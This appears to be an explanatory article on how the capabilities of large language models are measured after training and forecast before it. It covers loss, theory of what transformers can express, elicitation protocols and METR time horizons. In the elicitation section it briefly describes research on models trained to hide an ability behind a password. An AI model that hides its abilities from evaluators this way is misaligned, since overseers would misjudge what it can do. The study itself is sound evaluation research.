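# Measuring what large AI models can do after training and forecasting it before

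## What a capability limit is and how large models are made

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model does better on examples. The developer decides in advance how big the model will be, what data it will train on and how much computing to pay for. Predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder, and developers often find out only after they have built it, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

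A model's capability limit is the hardest level of a given kind of task that it can reach with the best available methods of use. These limits matter for safety as well as for business. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers could test the finished models but still could not determine their limits well enough to exclude this danger.

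### From plan to product

Engineers begin by choosing a model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside it), its number of parameters and its training data. These choices determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). "Compute" is also used loosely to mean the chips. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Such a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which engineers can calculate before training starts. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to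 train, and many took far less, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage. The model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The pretraining loss is the average error of these predictions on text kept out of training. Engineers can measure it at any point in the run and forecast it beforehand with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or amount of data. This stage produces a base model, which by default does little except continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions in the same style, since both patterns occur in the data.

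Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring program or a human judge rates the attempts, and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, names solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage, and stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. The effect on ability can be large. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and the later o3 has 0.902. IT之家, citing Kaplan's figures, reports that the three score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one number. Because their pretraining losses are nearly equal, most of the difference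 in scores presumably arose after pretraining.

The same weights can also give quite different results depending on how people use the model. A user may let the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing per question. A developer may connect it to a web browser or a program that runs code, or build it into an agent, a system that acts with little human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

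Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a simplified version of this sequence in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers build a large computer, pretrain a model on it, and then use prompts, further training or reinforcement learning to bring out what the model is capable of, a step called elicitation. Pachocki concedes that newer methods can blur the phases, but an outsider can still tell from the order when each quantity becomes available. Size, data and compute are known before training, loss is measured during it, and abilities are discovered only when somebody tries the model out. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that abilities would appear at the levels of loss where they did. He expects more of them as loss falls to about 0.7. "I don't know what those capabilities will be", he wrote, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz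 (thezvi) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Pretraining loss

Loss is the one number about a model's quality that is available throughout pretraining, and most forecasts of ability pass through it. Its formula is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. In words, it is the mean negative log probability of the next token. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a probability near 0 adds a great deal.

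In the test sentence "At night the owl hunts", a model might be scored on only the last three words, with each treated as one token. If it gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "owl" 0.25 and "hunts" 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is the loss, L, of 0.77. A second model that gives "owl" 0.5 and is otherwise the same has a loss of 0.54. Many writers quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. The first model has a perplexity of 2.15, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. L is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy loss".

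OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on its main test set, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to over 45%. Over the same period the models went from fluent conversation to new results in mathematics, which no one would expect from the loss figures alone.

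A loss figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more regular than ordinary prose, so a loss of 0.8 on it cannot be compared with a loss on web pages. The figure depends on the tokenizer too, the program that cuts text into tokens. Microsoft's reported loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model could be fairly compared with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer, as thezvi explains. A loss of zero is not a realistic target because even a perfect predictor could not predict everything people write. Pachocki admits, in a list of drawbacks that appears in Mint's *Explained*, that nobody knows how much is unpredictable.

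### What it takes to say that a model can do something

Testing models' capabilities became its own subfield, with attention from regulators and government grants, before researchers had looked closely at what it means for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) made this complaint in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

Saying that a model can or can't solve a problem is ambiguous without the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the tools available. Suppose a model solves a certain hard mathematics problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for ten attempts, 64% for fifty and 87% for a hundred, and passes 99% at 228. The extra attempts help if the user has a program that checks proofs, because the user can then discard the failures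 and keep a success. Without a checker, the user has many answers, nearly all of them wrong, and no way to identify a correct one. Tools may also change the success rate itself. If the model can run code to test its guesses, it might succeed in 40% of its attempts instead of 2%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning adds to a model, sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold δ, the model solves the task reliably. Between the two, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. If δ is one half, a problem the model solves 2% of the time falls in this middle range. Someone who needs only a rare success could set δ at 1% and would then call the same model capable. The definition makes the choice of thresholds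 explicit but leaves it to whoever applies it.

A capability is what a model can do at a stated success rate, with stated tools, attempts and effort, whether or not it does so by default. A capability claim should also state the kind of task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers the form "model f has capability g over domain A". For example, "adds whole numbers of up to ten digits" is more precise than "can add".

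The capability limit then follows. Write p(M, d, s) for the success rate of model M on tasks of difficulty d in setting s, where a setting is a particular combination of prompt, tools, attempts and effort. If S is the set of settings that people know how to arrange within a given budget, the limit at success rate r is

$$D(M, r) = \max\{\, d : \max_{s \in S}\, p(M, d, s) \ge r \,\}$$

The inner maximum picks the best way of using the model, and the outer one picks the hardest level at which that way reaches the required rate. Because S contains only known methods, finding a better prompt or tool can raise the limit without any change to the weights. S should exclude prompts that contain the answer, as well as lengthy further training, which arguably makes a new model.

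The formula also assumes that tasks can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, which is only roughly true for current models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. It is therefore safest to state a limit for a narrow kind of task.

Other definitions are stricter or looser. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the average score over many questions and many ordinary prompts stays clearly above a baseline. It calls a behaviour "latent" if it needs a special prompt or some steering to appear, and "absent" if it needs new training. An average over prompts is a sensible way to describe what ordinary users will meet, but it is too strict for defining a limit, because a determined user will look for the special prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring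 Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* considers a much looser definition, under which a model is capable of addition if any circuit inside it can add, even one that is never active when needed. That definition would include things no user could ever get out of the model.

### What a capability limit is not

Default behaviour is what a model does when simply asked to do a task. It may refuse, or give a two-line reply to a problem that needs a page of working, even though it can do the task. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) applies an older version of this distinction, from linguistics, to AI. In linguistics, competence is a speaker's ability to use what they know of a language, and performance is what they say. A tired speaker may say "the chickens crosses the road" and still know that plural subjects take plural verbs.

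A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and its results are usually reported as averages. Two models can have the same average but different limits. For example, if one model always solves the easier fifty of a hundred tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task in half of its attempts, both score 50%, but only the second ever solves the hardest task. A single failure is also weak evidence of a limit, because it may come from an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that misread the answer. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for weakness only in groups of similar tasks.

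The rate r sets how reliable the model must be, and the right value depends on who is using it. A company that wants a model to handle its accounts unsupervised may need 99.9%. An attacker who can try a thousand times, and can see immediately when an attack has worked, needs only a very low rate. The same model can therefore be far too unreliable for the company while easily meeting the attacker's requirement.

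The limit of one model is also different from the limit of a whole method of building models. METR, a group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates them by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The later figure is about 180 times the earlier one, so GPT-4's limit was not the limit of language models in general. The method also changed during that time. thezvi's reading is that pretraining loss at OpenAI hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. The whole method could still plateau, for instance through a shortage of data or energy, but one model's failures are poor evidence that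 it has.

### Two questions

Each task that a trained model completes shows that its capability limit is at least that high. To show that the limit is no higher, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails and some reason to think that nobody could have got it to succeed at them. METR had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, since the model solved some of the hardest ones it had. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66.

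Before a model is trained, the developer cannot test it and has only a design, data, a compute budget and results from earlier or smaller models. The forecasting problem is to work out how much can be predicted from these about D(M, r), for which kinds of task, and with what margin of error.

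## Why a model's limits cannot be worked out from its design

Nobody can currently work out a language model's capability limits before training from its architecture, data and compute budget, the way engineers can work out a bridge's load limit from its drawings. The usual explanation is that mathematical bounds on an architecture are too loose to show where a real model will fail, the architecture does not determine which weights training will find, and no known method can derive a list of abilities from the trained weights. Some theorists have tried to overcome these obstacles by deriving skills from the way loss falls.

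### What a transformer could compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer first gives every token position a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation at each position separately. The number of layers, or depth, is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a longer input does not get more consecutive steps of calculation.

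Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the class with NOT, AND, OR and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

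A transformer that answers immediately after reading its input, with no intermediate steps, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in earlier work and build on it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit. A constant number of levels of majority gates can compute the averages that attention needs, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the total depth constant. The result holds when the model's internal numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens. With constant precision, the bound tightens to AC⁰, the same class without majority gates, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

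Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. If they are right, no choice of weights lets a one-step transformer track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, or decide whether a path leads from one point to another in an arbitrarily large network of one-way links.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, lifts this bound. Each written token goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again, so the number of consecutive calculations grows with the amount of writing. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

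$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) intermediate tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The proof of the left-hand side uses a transformer that writes each move of the Turing machine as a token. To find the symbol under the machine's reading head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote.

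What a transformer can compute depends on how many tokens it writes before answering. For an input of length n, a transformer that writes about log n tokens is still limited to TC⁰. With about n tokens, it can simulate any finite-state machine, which is enough to track the shuffled cups. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. A limit proved for a single step therefore does not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

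### How far the bounds lie from real failures

The one-step bound concerns inputs of unlimited length, so the failure it guarantees may begin only with inputs longer than any that people use. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any finite-state pattern in strings of n symbols. A model with 80 layers, such as Llama 3.1 70B, therefore has the depth for at least 262,144 symbols. Eighty layers are also enough to find paths in a network of up to 2.1 billion points. However, the input format in that proof takes more than n² + n³ tokens for n points, so a context window of 256,000 tokens would be full at 63 points, long before depth became the limit, since 63 points need only 30 layers.

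Real models fail well before they reach the limits set by theory. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with experiments on 19 simple tasks, such as looking up an item in a list, adding binary numbers and deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. According to the TC⁰ theory, transformers can do 17 of the 19. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on each task separately and counted a task as easy if accuracy, corrected for guessing, reached 90% at the largest input size. The TC⁰ predictions matched the results on 10 of the 19 tasks. The researchers also gave 17 of the tasks to five large pretrained models with reasoning switched off, on inputs of up to 128 items, and the predictions matched the results on only 4. Calling every task hard would have matched 11 of the 19 results for the small models and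 15 of the 17 for the large ones.

This comparison doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that transformers can't solve certain problems, not that they will solve the rest. But that also makes the theorem a poor guide to a real model's limits. GPT-5 did better with reasoning switched on, as the results on chain of thought suggest it should. It then solved most of the tasks at the full 128 items, though not binary addition.

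### What training finds

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is the clearest case of a gap between what a design can express and what training finds. A transformer with the right weights can compute parity. Yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, accuracy on those same examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%, hardly better than guessing. Since the models failed to fit even their training examples, the obstacle was probably the training process rather than the architecture's expressive power.

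Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to a function's average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped:

$$as_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}|\,\big]$$

where x^{⊕i} is the string x with its i-th bit flipped. Every flip changes parity, so its sensitivity is n. The majority of a string changes only when the count is close to a tie, and its sensitivity grows only as √n. For highly sensitive functions, the weights that work lie in sharp, isolated spots, where a slight change to the weights ruins the result. Training moves through the space of weights in small steps and is unlikely to settle there. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) goes further and proves that transformers cannot learn parity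 at all once inputs are long enough.

Written steps help a transformer learn a rule as well as compute it. In a harder version of the parity problem, the relevant bits are a hidden subset of the input, and without written steps, no gradient-based training with finite precision can find the rule in polynomial time. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) breaks this problem into a hierarchy of two-bit parities, which a transformer can learn one after another.

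Even a trivial task can be hard to train a model on. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every sequence is a single symbol repeated. A transformer with the right weights can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size, but training gets harder as the vocabulary grows, even though each symbol still appears about 300 times. The cause is the model's last layer, which compresses the training signal from a large vocabulary into a much smaller internal vector.

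The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's training while keeping its design. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers failed to learn whether a given link exists in a network when they received feedback only on the final answer, but succeeded when the feedback covered every link. Comparing small and large models also supports this. The small models learned to judge majorities in strings, while the large pretrained models, with reasoning off, failed at this as the strings grew longer.

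Design does sometimes predict the outcome of training. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of a shuffling task like the five cups, and measured the longest input each could handle with 95% accuracy. The best fit was

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

where d is the number of layers. Each doubling of the input length took 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in their theoretical construction. This is a real success for theory, but under favourable conditions. The models trained on nothing but the task in question, the researchers knew an efficient solution in advance, and they still had to train models to get the constants. A general-purpose model learns from whatever its text contains, and nobody has a similar formula for, say, finding security flaws in software.

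*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) conjectures that a model trained to predict human text can acquire only the kinds of ability that the people who wrote the text had, though possibly to a superhuman degree. The paper contrasts this with trial-and-error learning, in which a system can find solutions that no person has found. Reinforcement learning in post-training is a form of trial-and-error learning, so even if the conjecture holds for base models, it does not let us infer a limit on finished models from the text they were trained on.

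### Reading the finished weights

After training, the weights completely describe the model, and in principle everything it can do follows from them. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour through its internal calculations. One of their best-known discoveries is the induction head, a two-layer circuit that locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it. They have found induction heads in language models of many sizes.

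Finding a component like this does not show how many lookups a model can chain together. Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers learned to do a single lookup of the induction-head type, but they managed two in a row only on the shortest inputs and never managed three.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes what researchers would have to do to explain an ability by a model's internal workings. They would have to find a simple internal circuit that tracks the ability, show that altering the circuit changes the behaviour, and show that the circuit predicts the behaviour without reference to the rest of the weights. The paper reports that such evidence is starting to appear for a handful of abilities. An earlier catalogue lists 137 abilities that seemed to arise only in larger models, and most have not been tested in this way.

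This work also starts with an ability that somebody has already seen in the model's behaviour and searches for the mechanism. An inventory of the model's abilities would require working in the opposite direction, from the weights to abilities that nobody had thought to test.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the nearest thing to an automatic inventory of a model's skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They ran a language model on a body of text and worked out how the weights would have to change to improve the prediction of each token. They then grouped tokens that called for similar changes, and many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. But the method finds only skills that the chosen text exercises, and somebody still has to decide what the tokens in each group have in common. It also gives no success rate on harder tasks. A capability limit depends on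 what happens over thousands of written tokens and with tools attached, so inferring it from the weights takes many more steps than inferring a single next-token prediction.

### The argument from undecidability

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to offer a quick way to show that nobody can work out a model's limits. It states that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of input-output behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Solving every quadratic equation correctly is one example. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with unlimited chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, so the theorem applies to those transformers.

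No one has ever deployed a transformer of that kind, because it needs unlimited output and internal numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. A real model has a fixed number format, a limited context window and a cap on how much it writes, so it always stops. If any randomness is fixed in advance, its behaviour is a finite table of inputs and outputs. The question is therefore decidable, since someone with enough time could run every input and find the answer.

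Testing every prompt is possible in principle but would take far too long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Faster methods may exist for particular questions. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out procedures that work on the models people build. An approximate answer is also often good enough. If an evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from a well-defined set, the measured success rate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate on that set when the model is used the same way.

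However, a model's capability limit depends on the best way of using it, which sampling tasks does not find. The evaluator would have to search for a prompt that works. Finding an input that makes a given circuit produce a given output is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in the worst case. This obstacle is more relevant than undecidability, but it also concerns the worst case, and a particular model may be easier to search.

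The same reasoning applies before training. A training run is a finite computation with a definite result, but the only known way to be sure of that result is to carry out the run.

### Theories that derive skills from loss

The strongest objection to the pessimistic argument is that skills might be predictable statistically, even though nobody can track what happens to each weight. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, so a theory connecting loss to skills might let researchers use forecasts of loss to forecast skills.

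Michaud and colleagues' quantization model is the best-developed attempt. They assume that knowledge and skill come in indivisible units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most useful quanta first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps to predict a share of tokens

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

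$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss above the floor a falls as N^{−α}. A smooth curve comes out of a large number of sudden steps.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia language models, a family of transformers of different sizes, where loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. The researchers infer that most predictions depend on many quanta, which the simple derivation leaves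 out.

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts well how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The model also assumes the power law. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to derive that law from the structure of the data, using the physics of how clusters form in random networks.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) added architecture to the theory by assuming that some fraction of the quanta lies outside what an architecture can express. A model learns those quanta less well or needs more parameters and data for them. Under this assumption, a more expressive architecture has lower loss at every size, but the exponent of the scaling law stays the same. Their experiments were consistent with this: a hybrid of attention layers and recurrent layers, which carry a running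 memory along the text, needed less data than a plain transformer, and the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. But they built the theory to explain an advantage they had already seen, and they warn against relying on its exact numbers. In addition, a variant of the recurrent layer that theorists think is less expressive scaled about equally well, which the theory does not obviously explain.

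The same project shows that a forecast of loss reveals little about a specific ability. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can express problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can express alone, but this proof did not help predict their hybrid's scores on code benchmarks. After pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored 17.1 and the comparable transformer scored 19.6. The hybrid pulled slightly ahead, with 32.9 against 32.1, only after a further stage of training on selected data. These scores do not contradict the proof, because writing code and simulating its execution are different tasks.

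To predict a specific ability with the quantization model, a forecaster would need to know which quanta the ability uses, how often each one helps to predict the training text, and how many examples a model needs to learn it. Suppose a skill depends on one quantum, which matters for one token in 10 billion, and a model needs 1,000 relevant tokens to learn it. The skill should then appear after 10 trillion tokens of training. If the true frequency is ten times lower, it should appear after 100 trillion, which may be more than developers have. Nobody has a list of quanta with their frequencies, and most abilities that matter for safety probably depend on many quanta.

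In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal try to explain how language models come to combine skills. They treat each piece of text as using a few randomly chosen skills, and assume that a model's excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum, reflects its error rate on questions about the text. A larger model with half the excess loss of a smaller one should then handle pairs of skills about as well as the smaller model handles single skills. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, far too many for the training text to cover, so competence on such sets would have to come from something other than memorised examples. A follow-up test called Skill-Mix asks models to write a short text that shows several randomly chosen skills at once, and GPT-4 did reasonably well with five.

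The theory makes this substantive prediction about abilities from loss, without any study of the weights. But it predicts what proportion of skills and combinations a model masters, not which ones. To say whether a planned model will be able to design a virus, for example, someone would have to list the skills the task requires and show that they occur in text in the random way the theory assumes. They would also have to know how well the model will perform each skill, but the theory gives only an average over all skills.

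## Measuring what a trained model can do

Evaluators measure what a finished model can do by giving it tasks of known difficulty, helping it perform as well as it can, and recording where it starts to fail. Nine countries and the European Union set out a common procedure for automated tests in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). After testing, evaluators need to put the results on a scale, because a list of passes and failures alone does not show the limit of the model's ability.

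### From a question to a result

The evaluator first writes down which ability the test measures and how to score it. The description should be narrow enough that two evaluators would agree on what counts as a success, such as "repairing a memory error in an open-source C program, scored by whether the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests" rather than "cybersecurity." The International Network considers it best practice to write and review the plan before anyone starts working with the model. Otherwise, once the results are in, evaluators may be tempted to choose whichever score best suits their conclusion.

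The tasks should range from ones the model will almost certainly pass to ones it will almost certainly fail. Evaluators also need human results on the same tasks to interpret their difficulty. METR times skilled people doing its tasks and takes the geometric mean. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time instead. Human results for long tasks are expensive and therefore rare. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer.

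Grading is simplest when a program can check the answer. For open-ended work, evaluators often use another language model with a written marking scheme, and they should check a sample of its marks against those of human markers. Evaluators also tend to leave out tasks that a machine cannot score.

Elicitation comes next, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a good model for it. The evaluator first measures a baseline, such as the model's score with a simple prompt, so that the effect of each addition is visible. The evaluator also decides how to analyse the results and runs a small pilot study. Then the search for better performance starts, with techniques such as these:

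- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split the task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or a program picks the best
- agent software, also called a scaffold, that leads the model through repeated rounds of acting and revising
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work

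The AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved results by about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. The evaluator also has to limit tokens and attempts. The limits should match the kind of user the test is about, because a lone amateur and a well-funded group differ in how much computing they can buy and how well they can write prompts or judge the answers.

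Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, is the most intrusive technique. It can stop a model from refusing or teach it to use an unfamiliar tool. Researchers can test any of these techniques on models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which techniques could bring out the ability without the password.

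If an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the score of the best one, part of that score is luck. If twenty prompts each give the model an even chance on each of 50 tasks, the best prompt will still score about 63% on average. Evaluators avoid this by splitting the tasks into separate sets. The International Network, following the UK protocol, suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a smaller share is enough for tuning when the collection of tasks is very large.

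Elicitation has no natural end, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. METR (2024) bases its rule on the cause of each failure. Evaluators may correct spurious failures even during the final test, for instance by repairing the fault and rerunning the task. They make an honest effort to reduce real weaknesses on the tuning tasks, but count any that remain in the final test as failures. For cases in between, one option is to fix at least the five most important types of failure on the tuning tasks and count the rest as real. Evaluators could add a numerical condition, such as stopping when three changes in a row have failed to raise the tuning score by more than its margin of error.

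The final run starts with a few tasks, to catch bugs, and then covers the whole set with several attempts at each task. The evaluator keeps complete logs and records the model version, the company hosting it, the safeguards in force and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. These details can change a ranking. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis at maximum effort, but the leading models tie at 62 at the more usual "xhigh" setting. Agent software can also affect scores. When METR moved the same tasks to a different system, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse.

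The result needs error bars. If a model succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks drawn at random, its measured rate is 90%, but the evaluator can only be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 72%. A proper report would read: "With a command line, high reasoning effort, a budget of two million tokens and one attempt per task, this version of the model succeeds at least 72% of the time at repairing memory errors that take a skilled programmer 15 minutes." This is only a lower bound, and a low score may have causes other than lack of ability.

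### METR's time horizon

METR combines results across all difficulty levels into a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For each model, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

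$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows invented results for a model that made 80 attempts, half at coding tasks and half at data analysis.

| Human time | Coding successes (of 10) | Data-analysis successes (of 10) | All successes (of 20) | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 8 | 18 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 5 | 14 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 0 | 6 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9% |

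The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable. The combined results are symmetrical, with as many successes at 15 minutes as failures at 16 hours (18), and as many successes at one hour as failures at four (14). The curve must therefore cross 50% halfway between one and four hours on a logarithmic scale, so h is 2 hours. A numerical search gives β ≈ 1.09. For the 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/1.09), or about 34 minutes.

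If all 80 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon would run from about 1.2 to 3.4 hours. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and so do attempts at similar tasks. To allow for this, METR (2026) repeatedly resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. It also gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate.

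The gap between the two horizons can be much larger than in the invented example. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It would be fair to summarize these results by saying either that the model can do five-hour tasks or that it is reliable for less than half an hour.

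METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, it estimates that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

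METR showed that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was sensitive to small changes in the analysis because the model had failed so few tasks. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. METR also tried counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours even though the model's record had improved, because the curve became steeper when it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. The choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the shape of the curve, and often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction.

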